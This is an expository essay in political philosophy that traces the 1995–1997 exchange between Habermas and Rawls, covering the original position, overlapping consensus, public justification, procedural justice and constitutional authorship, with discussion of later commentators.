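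Few citizens take part in more than a small portion of this process, and legitimacy still depends on what they could assent to. But reasons must actually move from the public sphere to the legislature and back. Where money or official secrecy blocks this movement, a parliament may follow every formal rule and still pass a statute that the people bound by it have no good reason to regard as their own.

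## Habermas's criticism of Rawls, March 1995

Habermas had just worked out his own account of law and democracy when *The Journal of Philosophy* asked him to criticize Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. His essay, "Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason", appeared in March 1995, and Habermas (1998) reprinted it in *The Inclusion of the Other*. He wrote that he admired Rawls's project and thought its main results correct, so his dissent would remain "a family quarrel". He explained that he had sharpened tentative doubts into objections because the journal's editors wanted an adversary. Kędziora (2019), in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*, notes that Habermas later called the essay a review of Rawls's book and admitted that he had understood the book only gradually.

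The essay follows the order of Rawls's theory, from the choice of principles in the original position, to their acceptance by citizens with different doctrines, to the constitution. Habermas feared that Rawls had weakened his case by conceding too much to opposing philosophical views.

### The design of the original position

In *Political Liberalism*, the parties in the original position represent citizens, much as a trustee acts for a client. Although the citizens have a sense of justice, the parties seek only their clients' advantage, and the veil of ignorance is meant to make the result fair. Habermas doubted that such representatives could understand the people they represent. Citizens of a just society respect other people's interests because just principles require it, and public argument can convince them that a policy is legitimate. The parties have to give both facts their proper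 weight, though they cannot reason as the citizens do.

Suppose a woman sends an agent to divide an inheritance with her brothers. An agent who understands only money can serve her well if she wants as much of it as possible. But if she wants a division that her brothers could regard as fair too, he has to know what fairness involves, and he is then no longer simply pursuing her advantage.

Rawls could give the parties more moral understanding, as he had already done to some extent in 1971 by assuming they know that they will keep whatever principles they choose. Habermas thought such additions permissible but wondered whether they defeat the purpose of the device, which was to get moral results from self-interested choosers by placing them under fair constraints. He traced the difficulty to Rawls's early hope of deriving justice from enlightened self-interest, because Rawls kept the device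 he had built for that purpose after giving up the hope.

Habermas acknowledged that this objection might matter little to the rest of the theory. In a review of James Gordon Finlayson's 2019 book *The Habermas-Rawls Debate*, Hinsch describes the original position as a device for organizing the premises of an argument. If that is all it is, the parties do not need to understand justice, because the philosopher making the argument and his readers do. The parties' limited outlook would matter only if it distorted the theory's results.

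Habermas argued that Rawls's use of self-interested choosers distorts the treatment of rights. Such choosers can value things only by how useful they are to themselves, so Rawls had them treat liberties as one kind of primary good among others, such as income. Habermas objected that rights regulate how people may act toward one another and are not things people can own shares of. People have equal rights only if they recognize each other as free and equal.

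Habermas based this objection on a distinction between norms and values. A norm, such as one against torture, is either valid or invalid, and a valid norm binds everyone it addresses. Norms for the same people must not contradict one another. Values, by contrast, are held to different degrees, as when people value quiet slightly or greatly above convenience. They guide only the people who hold them and compete all the time, and a group may rank them differently from one year to the next.

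Rawls gave the equal basic liberties absolute priority over his second principle. Habermas cited the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had shown how hard it is to justify this priority to people who consider only their own interests. Someone who regards free speech as one good among many might sensibly give up a little of it for a much larger income, but he has no reason to make that trade if he regards free speech as something he and his fellow citizens owe one another.

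Rawls repaired the argument in two ways. He counted as primary goods only what serves the plans and moral development of citizens "as free and equal persons", and he guaranteed the "fair value" of liberty, meaning a real opportunity to use it. Two citizens may have the same right to run for office even if only one can afford a campaign. Habermas claimed that this gap between having and using can exist only for rights, not goods, so Rawls must have been treating liberties as rights after all. That claim is doubtful, since a person can own books without being able to read them. But the repairs show that Rawls needed the idea of free and equal citizens to reach a result he could not have derived from self-interest.

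Habermas's more fundamental objection, to the veil of ignorance, builds on his earlier point that a person who applies Kant's test alone judges from their own standpoint what everyone could will. Rawls solved this problem by withholding from the parties any knowledge of what divides them, whereas Habermas proposed to widen each person's view.

Habermas argued that withholding information commits the philosopher to claiming that the veil hides everything that could bias the choice, but nothing that free and equal citizens might have good reason to consider. In Rawls's theory the veil lifts in stages, as imagined delegates write a constitution, legislators pass statutes and judges apply them. Nothing revealed at these later stages may upset the principles. To be sure of this, the philosopher would have to foresee much of the information he had kept from the parties. He would also have to know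 that his basic concepts, such as fair cooperation, will hold up against whatever people later learn from moral experience.

Suppose a philosopher had designed the choice when he and all his readers considered housework and childcare private matters. His parties would have compared offices, incomes and votes without asking who does the unpaid work. The veil would have hidden each party's sex, so no man could have favored men, but it could not have added a question that the designer had never thought of.

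In Habermas's alternative, the participants know who they are and take up one another's perspectives aloud, as discourse ethics requires. As they argue, they set aside what matters only to one person or group, until they find interests they all share. Suppose a town is debating whether shops must close on Sundays. A churchgoer says that the rule protects the Sabbath, a Muslim baker answers that his holy day is Friday, and a cashier with no religion says that she wants to be free when her children are. The churchgoer may then realize that much of what she values is having her whole family at home. They have discovered a common interest in shared free time that nobody had named at the start, though they have not settled the rule. Unlike Rawls's parties, who leave their differences behind before they begin to reason, these people do so during the argument and know what they are setting aside.

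Most of these objections concern the design of Rawls's imagined agreement, though Melkevik (1997), in *Du contrat à la communication*, read them as counting against every imagined agreement. He took Habermas to be rejecting all hypothetical models of autonomy, on the ground that modern people have to create their norms out of their own resources, whereas Rawls has them draw on a philosopher's model. But a philosopher could imagine an agreement among people who know their circumstances, care about justice and understand rights as rights. Thomas Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject, which Habermas mentioned with approval, needs neither a veil of ignorance nor self-interested choosers.

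Habermas could not have rejected all imagined agreement without also rejecting his discourse principle (D), which refers to what people could agree to. The editors of *The Inclusion of the Other* describe (D) as pointing to an ideal procedure, a standard by which people can criticize their actual discussions. Only his argument about later learning applies to every imagined agreement, however well designed, because no philosopher can include a consideration nobody has thought of yet. That argument concerns what philosophers can know. It gives them a good reason to submit their principles to real discussion, but it does not show that real agreement makes principles right.

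Finlayson argues that Habermas misread Rawls's principles for the basic structure as a general theory of right conduct. Kędziora defends Habermas by pointing out that Rawls justifies the principles first and only then turns them into a constitution and statutes, so the principles resemble moral norms more than laws. Finlayson's correction weakens any direct comparison between the original position and discourse ethics. But Habermas's criticism of the veil of ignorance still applies, because someone designing a principle for institutions can overlook something as easily as someone designing one for individuals.

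### Acceptance and acceptability

Rawls relied on the original position, but he also asked whether citizens with different doctrines could form an overlapping consensus on his principles. Habermas questioned whether this consensus would help to justify the principles or would show only that a society based on them would be stable.

Habermas argued that Rawls wrongly treated the overlapping consensus as the same kind of test as his 1971 question about stability. A philosopher can answer the 1971 question within the theory, because he stipulates that the society is just and reasons about how people who grow up in it would develop. The overlapping consensus depends on "real citizens of flesh and blood", who may dispute the theory's premises, and nobody can stipulate what they will conclude. Rawls himself had asked what would happen if the principles failed to win the support of reasonable doctrines,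 and had answered that one would have to see whether acceptable changes to the principles would help. Habermas inferred that the outcome must be open, so a philosopher can try to predict how the debate would go but cannot use that prediction as a step in the proof.

Habermas distinguished acceptance, which may be enough to keep the peace, from acceptability, which a conception of justice has only if there are good reasons to support it. Suppose two religious communities in one country support freedom of worship only because each fears losing a civil war, while those in a neighboring country support it because they believe forced worship is wrong. A survey might find ninety percent support in each country, but it would not show which population had been convinced or whether the reasons that convinced it were good.

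Habermas argued that if the overlapping consensus served only stability, it would be an "index of the utility" of Rawls's theory and would not confirm that the theory is correct. He did not think Rawls wanted this, but suspected him of merging the questions of stability and correctness. He quoted the 1985 essay, in which Rawls described his aim as practical and offered his conception as a basis for willing agreement rather than as true. Habermas replied that citizens must be convinced of a conception before their agreement can stabilize anything, so a government cannot persuade them that a constitution is just by telling them how stable it will be once they believe so.

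Habermas warned Rawls against confusing actual acceptance with validity. This was consistent with his demand, since 1983, for real discourse, because he valued real discussion for letting people test reasons that one person cannot test alone. Agreement that people reach from fear or habit has not passed this test. He wanted Rawls to expose the theory to public debate and count the result as evidence for or against it, but he denied that widespread support could take the place of a claim to be right. He insisted more firmly than Rawls that what people accept may differ from what they have good reason to accept.

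Gledhill (2011), in *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure*, complains that Habermas leaves Rawls "damned if he does and damned if he doesn't". Habermas objects when Rawls makes the justification of his theory depend on an overlapping consensus, but in *Between Facts and Norms* he also objects that the theory is too remote from real institutions. Rawls can escape this dilemma by giving a consensus as much weight as the reasons that produced it. Hinsch agrees with Finlayson that Rawls had done this from the start, since the consensus had to come from moral deliberation and critical reflection. If they are right, Rawls never relied on mere acceptance, but he would still have to explain how much a reasoned consensus adds to principles he already considers justified.

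That was hard to explain because Rawls would not call his conception true. He called it reasonable, and Habermas found two meanings in the word. First, it could mean for norms roughly what "true" means for statements of fact. Rawls came close to this when he called political convictions objective if intelligent and conscientious people, who knew the relevant facts and had reflected properly, would eventually endorse them. Habermas welcomed this account, although it refers only to what people would endorse under suitable conditions. Second, "reasonable" could describe the attitude of people who believe their own doctrine but accept that others may honestly disagree.

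Habermas thought that Rawls generally preferred this second meaning, and that it gave the conception of justice too little authority of its own. The conception could then be true only if it followed from a true religion or philosophy, and someone neutral between doctrines cannot say which one is true. He considered this backwards, arguing that people judge a worldview largely by whether it enables them to live authentically, whereas questions of justice have answers that everyone could have reason to accept. He also asked whether Europe's religious conflicts could have ended if toleration had not been morally valid independently of religion. Exhaustion may explain why the fighting stopped, but it gives a strong majority no reason to keep tolerating a weak minority.

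Kędziora raises a practical worry about agreement that rests on different doctrines. A liberal follower of John Stuart Mill and a Catholic may both endorse Rawls's two principles but interpret them so differently that they cannot agree about abortion. They might then agree on little more than the wording. Hinsch answers a similar criticism by noting that citizens also share the political ideas from which Rawls argued for the principles. This makes their consensus more than verbal, but the Catholic and the follower of Mill may still weigh those ideas differently. They have to argue about particular cases to learn how far they agree.

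### A constitution that citizens inherit

In the last part of his criticism, Habermas argued that Rawls's theory leaves citizens too little to decide. Liberals have traditionally stressed freedom of belief, personal liberty and property, while republicans have stressed the right to take part in government. Rousseau and Kant tried to derive both from autonomy, and Habermas credited Rawls with the same aim. But he thought Rawls defeated it by settling the principles before any actual citizens are involved. For them, he wrote, "all of the essential discourses of legitimation have already taken place within the theory". He thought they could not regard their constitution as a project that each generation continues, and that their public reasoning only helped to preserve an existing order peacefully. Habermas granted that Rawls did not intend this.

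Habermas's example was the boundary between private and public life. On his reading, Rawls's basic liberties mark off in advance a private sphere that democratic legislation may not touch. But the boundary has shifted throughout history, and he thought the development of the welfare state showed that citizens themselves must debate where to draw it. He started instead by asking which rights people must grant one another if they want to regulate their common life by law. He argued that law requires private liberties, because without them nobody would have the status of a legal person, and that it is legitimate only if these same people can see themselves as its joint authors. Private liberty and self-government therefore depend on each other, and neither has priority.

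Hinsch thinks part of this criticism is mistaken, because Rawls's first principle includes both private and political liberties and does not rank the private ones higher. But Hinsch agrees that in Rawls's theory, moral reasoning alone determines all the basic rights, including the right to vote. The constitutional convention that applies the principles is imaginary, like the original position, so it cannot give an existing constitution democratic legitimacy. Hinsch suggests treating Rawls's basic rights as moral requirements for any just constitution, and letting citizens choose democratically among the reasonable ways of meeting them.

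A hypothetical convention may show that a constitution is fair, but it cannot make anybody an author of it, because people become authors only by doing something. Real authorship is rare in Habermas's theory too. Most people are born under a constitution that others wrote, and in a 1994 passage that Hinsch quotes, Habermas described legitimate laws as those that everyone affected "would have been capable of passing" collectively. His advantage over Rawls is smaller than he suggested, and is mainly that he treats the constitution as unfinished, so the people who inherit it can argue about it again.

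### What philosophers may settle

Both men wanted political philosophy to be modest. Rawls tried to avoid disputes about truth, reason and the nature of persons. Habermas thought Rawls could not avoid them, because Rawls's own concepts of the person and the reasonable already committed him to positions on these questions. He thought philosophers should debate such questions openly and be modest instead about the content of just institutions. In his view, their task is to clarify the moral point of view and the democratic procedure, and to analyze the conditions under which people can argue and negotiate rationally. The participants must answer the substantive questions themselves, though philosophers may join those debates.

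Habermas kept to this division of labor on the distribution of wealth, offering no counterpart to Rawls's principle about the least advantaged. Gledhill quotes Habermas's remark that when Rawls derives such principles he is "speaking as a citizen of the United States". Habermas left citizens much less to decide about basic rights. The editors of *The Inclusion of the Other* explain that his citizens must first grant one another the greatest possible measure of equal individual liberties, along with rights of membership and legal protection. This is close to Rawls's first principle, and Habermas reached it by analyzing the ideas of law and self-government, not through actual debate. A citizen who wanted fewer liberties and more religious guidance from the state would therefore enter the debate with the matter already decided.

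Habermas could answer that these rights make the debate possible, and that people cannot coherently argue against their own right to argue. This defends the rights to speak and vote better than it defends the freedom to live privately as one likes. Gledhill acknowledges that the procedure is not purely formal, since it relies on the value of autonomy, but he points out that participants can use it to question its own background assumptions. For example, they might conclude that their rules of debate favor the well educated, and change those rules. This leaves them more to decide than a finished set of principles would. But they can make such changes only by arguing as equals, a requirement Habermas had already settled for them.

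## Rawls's reply, March 1995

Rawls replied to Habermas in the same issue of *The Journal of Philosophy*, and in 1996 he added the reply to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism* as its ninth and last lecture. He spent most of the reply explaining his own theory. Kędziora counts only two remarks on how that theory differs from Habermas's: Rawls called his own view political and Habermas's comprehensive, and he observed that they use different devices to represent a fair point of view.

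### Two differences

According to Rawls, Habermas wanted a general account of meaning, reference, and truth or validity that would cover theoretical questions as well as morality and law. Rawls offered a conception of justice for a society's main institutions and hoped to leave the rest of philosophy as it is. A believer who thinks that moral norms are valid because God commands them must reject Habermas's view that their validity consists in what people could agree to in rational discourse. She can still accept freedom of conscience, perhaps for reasons drawn from her faith. Rawls therefore did not want to use either Habermas's philosophy or her religious view to justify a constitution.

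Habermas could argue that agreement under ideal conditions makes a norm right. Rawls's restraint meant he could neither assert nor deny this, because reasonable citizens disagree about what makes anything right.

Kędziora finds it hard to say whether only Habermas's theory is comprehensive. Rawls counts a theory as comprehensive if it takes sides in philosophical controversies, and it is not clear that his own avoids this. For instance, he assumed that people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion, whereas some believers attribute unbelief to pride or sin. Citizens can also accept much of Habermas's account of democracy, such as the requirement that laws survive open debate, without accepting his theory of meaning. Habermas does claim more than Rawls, but the difference between them is less sharp than Rawls made it.

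Rawls's other remark concerned what he called devices of representation, which are imagined situations that help people see what their convictions about fairness imply. He used the original position, and Habermas used the ideal discourse situation. Habermas's participants argue with one another, whereas one person can work out what Rawls's parties would choose. Habermas had objected to this feature of the original position since 1983.

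### The charge of monologue

Rawls answered the objection by asking who uses the device. In *Political Liberalism* he had distinguished the standpoints of the parties, of citizens in a well-ordered society, and of "you and me", who are working out the theory and examining it. The parties and the citizens are characters in the theory, while you and I are real people who decide whether it is acceptable.

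Besch, in *Patterns of Justification*, quotes a passage from Rawls's 2001 restatement that explains how this works. People build into the original position the restrictions they themselves consider fair, then work out which principles the parties would select. Rawls conjectured that "you and I, here and now" will regard these principles as best supported. If we cannot endorse them on due reflection, the conjecture has failed.

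In his reply to Habermas, Rawls said that this examination takes place in civil society. Citizens carry it on over time, individually and in associations, and philosophers take part with no more authority than anyone else. He therefore denied that the original position is monological in a way that damages it. One person can construct it alone, and other citizens can still dispute whether it is an accurate model.

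Rawls asked citizens to limit themselves to public reason when they decide basic political questions in official settings or at the polls. Public reason means arguments from political values that others can share. But in his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he wrote that this limit does not apply to the "background culture" of civil society. He noted that people who seem to reject public reason sometimes want full and open discussion there, and he added, "With this political liberalism fully agrees."

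Rawls's reply answers the complaint that he set himself up as an expert. In 1983 Habermas had said Rawls should present his principles as one participant's contribution to a public argument, and Rawls now said they were exactly that.

Tomé (2025), in *Uma disputa em família*, notes that Rawls changed his description of the family as a basic institution after feminist critics objected to it. In the 1997 essay, Rawls discussed the division of labor within the family and cited one of these critics, Susan Moller Okin. Real people had raised a question Rawls had neglected, as Habermas said they would.

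But those critics were mostly academics, and Rawls's "you and I" requires no conversation at all, since a reader can compare the theory with her own convictions alone. Rawls did not describe how a farm worker's objection would reach the theory, or what would show that citizens had rejected it. He relied on discussion in real societies, but he did not give any particular discussion or its result a definite role in the argument for his principles.

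### Three kinds of justification

Habermas had asked whether an overlapping consensus helps justify a political conception or only makes a society stable. Rawls answered by distinguishing three kinds of justification: pro tanto, full and public.

Pro tanto (Latin for "to that extent") justification uses only political values and requires a conception to be complete. A conception is complete if its political values, suitably ordered, give a reasonable answer to all or nearly all questions about constitutional essentials and basic justice. Rawls proposed to check this against a wide range of political questions. A conception that ranks free speech, equality and public order might give good answers about censorship and voting rights, but none about whether parents may keep their children out of school for religious reasons. To settle that question, citizens would have to appeal to a religious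 or philosophical doctrine that others reject.

Freyenhagen (2011), in *Taking reasonable pluralism seriously*, places the original position and the search for reflective equilibrium at this level. One careful person could carry out both. Besch adds that several liberal conceptions may be complete, so a citizen can reasonably reject one in favor of another. The justification is also provisional, because nonpolitical values might outweigh the political ones once citizens consider everything they believe.

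Each citizen carries out full justification separately. Rawls assumed that she holds both a political conception and a comprehensive doctrine. She embeds the conception in the doctrine "as either true or reasonable", depending on what the doctrine allows. A Catholic might hold that the principle of religious liberty is true because human dignity requires it. A skeptic who believes that no moral claim is true might call the same principle reasonable. Each must also decide how much political values weigh against other values. Rawls could not decide this for them, because ranking all values would have made his own conception comprehensive.

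A real citizen may refuse at this point. Freyenhagen's example is abortion, where someone who accepts the relevant political values may still rank a religious value above them. Rawls argued that political values are "very great values" and therefore hard to override, and that most people's doctrines are loose enough to accommodate them. Freyenhagen objects that the first claim only asserts what Rawls needed to show, since other values sometimes outweigh even important ones. The second is plausible for many people, but it gives a citizen with a strict doctrine no reason to put political values first.

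Public justification occurs when all reasonable members of society have embedded the shared conception in their own doctrines and take into account that the others have done the same. Rawls insisted that the contents of these doctrines "have no normative role in public justification". The Catholic does not examine or borrow the skeptic's reasons for religious liberty, and gives some weight only to the existence of the consensus.

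An overlapping consensus helps assure citizens that their constitution is legitimate. Its popularity does not make a principle just, and Rawls had already argued for the content of his principles from political values. But someone who supports a constitution helps the state coerce everybody who lives under it, and Rawls's principle of legitimacy requires that they can reasonably endorse its essentials. If she reasons alone, she can only suppose that they can. Once they have endorsed the essentials, each from their own convictions, she has much better grounds for thinking so. Freyenhagen describes public justification as a search for this assurance. He adds that an overlapping consensus confirms that people can find fair principles while respecting their different doctrines.

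Kędziora goes further and calls the consensus a decisive reason, without which Rawls's principles have no justification. This seems too strong as a claim about the principles' content, because the argument from political values supports that content whether or not anyone has agreed. But Kędziora is right about the complete justification that Rawls described, because it requires the consensus to exist.

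Rawls's citizens do not reach their consensus by jointly working out a basis for their conception of justice, as Habermas wanted, so Freyenhagen finds the word "public" somewhat misleading. Kędziora doubts that they could even know that the consensus exists. They see each other's doctrines only from the outside, so they cannot tell whether a neighbor has fitted the conception into his beliefs. He may praise religious liberty only because he fears a majority of another faith. Rawls did not count such support as part of the consensus, but citizens who do not look into one another's reasons are unlikely to detect it.

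Freyenhagen also reports that Rawls seems to have thought modern democracies contained the materials for a liberal conception of justice but had not yet reached an overlapping consensus on political liberalism. If so, Rawls's principles lacked public justification in 1995, however good his arguments for them were. He could defend only the possibility of a consensus, and he did so with a conjecture based on history. After Europe's religious wars, people reluctantly accepted toleration as the only workable alternative to endless civil strife. Those who lived with its benefits could come to value it for its own sake, agree first on liberal constitutional principles, and later on a whole political conception of justice.

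Freyenhagen points out that the bare logical possibility of a consensus would not have been enough for Rawls. Rawls wanted to give people reasonable hope for a just society, and a consensus that could arise only through brainwashing or luck would not do that. He made actual agreement a condition of complete justification, but he could argue only about an agreement that citizens might reach. His position was closer to Habermas's than their dispute suggests, since Habermas also valued real agreement but defined valid norms by what people could agree to.

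### Reflective equilibrium among many people

The agreement Rawls had in mind is more demanding than a vote. A person's reflective equilibrium, the fit between her principles and her considered judgments, is wide if she has weighed the leading rival conceptions of justice and the arguments for them. It is general if all citizens affirm the same conception in this way. Someone who has always favored equal liberty and has never heard a serious case for utilitarianism may have consistent views, but her equilibrium is narrow, and it would still be narrow however many people shared it.

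Rawls used general and wide reflective equilibrium as his main test of what is reasonable, where Habermas used agreement in ideal discourse. He thought the two were similar because people can approach either through discussion but never fully reach it. But each of Rawls's citizens works toward her own equilibrium. Others may offer her arguments and alternatives she had overlooked, but the test is whether the conception of justice fits her convictions and everyone else's. Habermas, by contrast, required participants to convince one another with reasons they share.

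Besch finds a tension between this test and the rule that the contents of comprehensive doctrines play no part in public justification. If all of a person's convictions count toward her equilibrium, her religious convictions count too, and she cannot coherently accept a conception that conflicts with them. On one reading Besch considers, Rawls removes the conflict by stipulating that reasonable doctrines fit the commitments of reasonable citizens. He then does not have to adapt his principles to every creed, but the agreement becomes less informative, because reasonable citizens accept the basic political values by definition.

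### Fair procedures and just results

Habermas had claimed that his theory was more modest than Rawls's because it analyzed only the procedure by which people settle questions of justice and left most of the answers to them. Rawls replied that nobody can explain why a procedure is fair without relying on views about which results are just. Gledhill traces the terms of this reply to Stuart Hampshire, who had separated the justice of a procedure from the justice of its outcome, and Joshua Cohen, who had argued against separating them.

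Two examples from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* show how people judge a procedure by its results. People can divide a cake fairly by letting one person cut it and take the last piece. They call this method fair because they already think the shares should be equal, and it gives the cutter a strong reason to make them equal. A criminal trial is less reliable, but people also judge its rules by whether they tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

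Gambling looks like an exception, because the correct distribution of winnings is simply whichever one fair bets produce. Rawls had therefore used it in 1971 as his main example of "pure procedural justice", but in 1995 he set it aside as a special case. Gledhill notes that a distribution of money is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it, since people must actually place the bets.

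Habermas called norms valid if people *could* agree to them, so a norm can be valid before anyone has discussed it. For him, then, discourse does not justify norms in the way that betting justifies winnings, which are fair only if the bets were actually made. Rawls has a similar difficulty, because he called the original position a case of pure procedural justice although nobody ever carries it out. In both theories, the reasons that support a result must matter as well as the procedure.

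Rawls argued that Habermas's procedure contains values of its own, including impartiality, equality, openness to every person and every relevant argument, and freedom from coercion. Habermas expected a discussion to produce reasonable results only to the extent that it met such conditions. We call such a discussion fair partly because we value treating people in these ways, and partly because we expect it to lead to terms that serve everyone's interests. If a council seemed to follow all the rules but concluded every year that one ethnic group should do forced labor, most of us would infer from the result that the discussion had gone wrong.

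He also argued that legitimacy is too weak a standard if it depends on procedure alone. An unjust law can be legitimate if a parliament passes it properly under a just constitution. But the procedure sets no definite limit to the injustice it allows, and if unjust laws accumulate, the society will cease to be well ordered. Judging whether its laws are legitimate therefore requires judging whether its constitution is just. According to Tomé, Rawls had made a related point in 1971, when he said that no system of checks and balances guides politics to just outcomes like an invisible hand, and that such a system also depends on the public's sense of justice.

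Habermas later answered that Rawls had missed what he meant by a procedure. He meant a practice of argument organized to support the assumption that its results are rationally acceptable. Gledhill agrees that Rawls criticized a position Habermas did not hold, a thin neutrality between competing claims. Gledhill thinks the two disagree about whether separate principles must regulate the procedure or whether the practice of arguing already contains the values it needs.

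Rawls's argument still weakens Habermas's claim to modesty, because Habermas has to defend equality and freedom however he introduces them. But it does not show that citizens need a finished list of principles before they can begin to argue.

### Making and revising a constitution

Habermas had complained that Rawls's citizens inherit principles that a philosopher has already justified, and so cannot regard the constitution as their own project. Rawls replied that citizens can revise the constitution and that a just one remains something for them to work toward. He intended the imaginary convention and legislature in his theory to help citizens organize their thinking about whether an actual constitution or statute is just, not to replace real conventions and legislatures.

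Rawls also denied that the basic liberties restrict the people's will in advance. In his view, the people themselves write these liberties into the constitution through their constituent power, the authority to make the law that binds governments. Gledhill quotes the philosopher Samuel Freeman, who describes Rawls's "people" as idealized free and equal persons, united in one legal body, who make this higher law so that it expresses the values of public reason. On this reading, Rawls's answer depends heavily on an idealized author. A real majority that wrote a constitution without freedom of conscience would not have acted as "the people" in this sense.

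No generation needs to remake a constitution that is already just. For Rawls, citizens have political autonomy if they live under a reasonably just constitution, understand and endorse it, and adjust it as circumstances require. A woman born fifty years after the founding can do this even though other people wrote the constitution. If she could be free only by writing a new constitution, she would have to discard good laws merely because they were old, and her children would have to discard hers.

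She also needs a real share in lawmaking. Tomé defends Rawls against the complaint that he valued the political liberties only as means to other ends. He points out that Rawls gave them a special place and treated his first principle as one of equal political participation. In 1997 Rawls wrote that unanimity is rare in political life, so a reasonable democratic constitution must let citizens decide by majority or some other plurality vote.

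This is a good answer to the demand that every generation be the author of its constitution, which Habermas could not meet for most citizens either. But someone has to judge whether the inherited constitution is just. Rawls's citizens must endorse it with understanding, and they can hardly do so without hearing from the people who think it treats them badly. If they keep it out of habit, they may live under excellent laws without being autonomous in Rawls's sense. To be autonomous, they need much of the public argument Habermas wanted, although they need not write a new constitution.

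Rawls also set a limit to revision, allowing citizens to adjust the basic liberties but not to abolish them. In *Political Liberalism* he maintained that repealing the First Amendment, which protects freedom of religion and speech in the United States, would be a constitutional breakdown rather than a valid amendment, even if the repeal followed the proper procedure. Habermas also had grounds to reject such a repeal, because people who had lost those liberties could no longer argue as equals about whether to restore them.

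## The second reply and later readings, 1996 to 2026

Habermas answered Rawls in a second essay, "'Reasonable' versus 'True,' or the Morality of Worldviews," which appeared in German in 1996 and in English two years later. By then Rawls had explained that public justification takes place once all reasonable citizens have fitted the same political conception into their own religious or philosophical doctrines. Habermas objected that if each citizen endorses the principles for private reasons that the others do not examine, nobody judges the principles from a standpoint they all share. He concluded that Rawls had made the validity of a conception of justice depend on a "lucky convergence" of worldviews.

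### The missing standpoint

According to Habermas, Rawls's citizen can ask from within her own doctrine whether the political conception is right, and she can observe that other people have accepted it too. But she cannot examine with them, as one of "us", whether it is equally in everyone's interest. She learns from observation only that they agree, and her own convictions give her reasons that they need not accept.

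Habermas compared such a consensus to a compromise. Two brothers may agree to sell their late mother's house, one because he needs the money and the other because he is tired of mowing the lawn. Their different reasons do not matter if they only want a sale, but to decide whether the sale is fair to their sister, they need a reason that holds for all three of them. Habermas thought that people who argue about validity always want everyone to accept the conclusion for the same reasons. Rawls's citizens have moral reasons rather than mere preferences, but like the brothers, they reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

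Rawls had written that public justification "happens" when all reasonable citizens have done their separate work, and Habermas italicized the verb. He took it to show that Rawls treated consensus as something citizens observe, when they should reach it by arguing. He borrowed the German philosopher Rainer Forst's description of this as a "private use of reason with public-political intent".

Habermas also compared the first stage of Rawls's procedure to the Golden Rule. At this stage, a person works out principles alone and rejects whatever she thinks other reasonable people would find unacceptable. But she judges this by her own idea of what politics covers and what matters in it. Someone who enjoys blunt criticism can likewise follow the Golden Rule and hurt others by criticizing them bluntly. Habermas argued that the test becomes impartial only when everybody applies it, each from their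 own position. Rawls left this step for the end, after each citizen has tried to fit the conception into her doctrine.

At that point other citizens can refuse. They may disagree about where politics ends, for instance about how far the separation of church and state limits what religious organizations may do. They may also rank political values differently, with one citizen valuing voting for its own sake and another only as a protection for private liberty. Habermas expected people to settle most such disputes, if necessary by revising the constitution. He thought that when others veto a conception, its author learns that it still reflected his own outlook more than he had realized. Rawls's scheme therefore leaves some room for learning from real people, but only indirectly, because they report whether the conception fits their doctrines and do not argue about it together.

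A Catholic who wants the law to prohibit abortion may refuse for a more fundamental reason, holding that the inviolability of life outweighs any political value. Rawls treated abortion as a question of how to balance political values, and he expected citizens to argue in political terms. Habermas objected that Rawls could ask this of them only after they had reached a consensus on the essentials. Until then, no supreme court or other neutral authority can tell the Catholic that political values come first. Rawls asserted this priority, or hoped that believers would recognize it, but Habermas thought he needed to say that practical reason requires it, whatever anyone's doctrine teaches. Otherwise Rawls relies on reasonable doctrines to validate the conception of justice while using that conception to decide which doctrines are reasonable.

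Habermas proposed to move the last stage to the beginning. Citizens would test rival conceptions of justice in public deliberation, and a conception would get its authority from the conditions under which they argued. He doubted that Rawls's citizens have the last word if they take no part in formulating the ideas they are asked to endorse. Rawls had even hoped that his conception would lead people to adjust their doctrines to fit it, and this gives the philosopher more influence than an ordinary citizen. Habermas thought a philosopher should instead look for the impartial standpoint in society, where social movements already use it to criticize existing institutions.

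"Lucky" overstates the case, because Rawls argued for his principles from political values before he asked whether believers could accept them. He also had a reason to ask this, and Habermas credited him with it: moral norms remain an abstract imposition unless people can connect them with their own plans and ways of life. The objection about priority is harder to answer, because Rawls needed a standard for sorting doctrines before any consensus existed.

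But that objection is about the kind of reasons citizens have. It does not by itself require a conversation, since one careful person might find reasons that hold for everybody. Only the argument about vetoes depends on real people, who may point out a bias that the person proposing a principle cannot see.

### Rawls makes room for discourse theory

Rawls did not answer the second essay point by point, but in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) he described a standpoint that citizens share and included Habermas's view in it. Public reason, he wrote, draws on a family of political conceptions, of which his own is only one. The family also includes Catholic ideas of the common good, when people express them in political values, and "Habermas's discourse conception of legitimacy". A footnote cites the pages where Habermas defines the discourse principle. One legislator may therefore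 defend a bill by arguing that all citizens could assent to it in rational discourse, another may defend it by appeal to the original position, and both are using public reason.

Every conception in the family has to satisfy Rawls's criterion of reciprocity. Anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must believe that other citizens could reasonably accept them as free equals, and not because they are dominated, manipulated or under pressure from a weak social position. Rawls's example was Michael Servetus, whom the authorities of Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but Calvin could not expect him to accept the reason as a free and equal citizen. Rawls thought that slavery, a property qualification for voting and denying women the vote also violate the criterion.

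This criterion partly supplies the standpoint that Habermas had found missing. A Catholic and an atheist can both ask whether free and equal citizens could reasonably accept a law. They can discuss the answer without examining each other's beliefs about God, but each can also answer alone. Rawls asked citizens to think of themselves "as if they were legislators", and he noted the resemblance to Kant's idea of an original contract. He considered an exercise of power proper if those exercising it sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that others might accept them, a standard people can meet even when they are wrong about what others might accept.

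Rawls wanted real discussion as well. He now described his subject as deliberative democracy, in which citizens exchange reasons and suppose that discussion may change their opinions. He called for public financing of elections and for occasions for orderly and serious discussion of basic questions, because he thought the pursuit of campaign money had paralyzed the political system's ability to deliberate. He also wanted the list of permissible conceptions to stay open, so that groups whose claims arise from social change could find a political voice. These are conditions for governing a democracy well, but Rawls did not say that a principle becomes valid by surviving such discussions.

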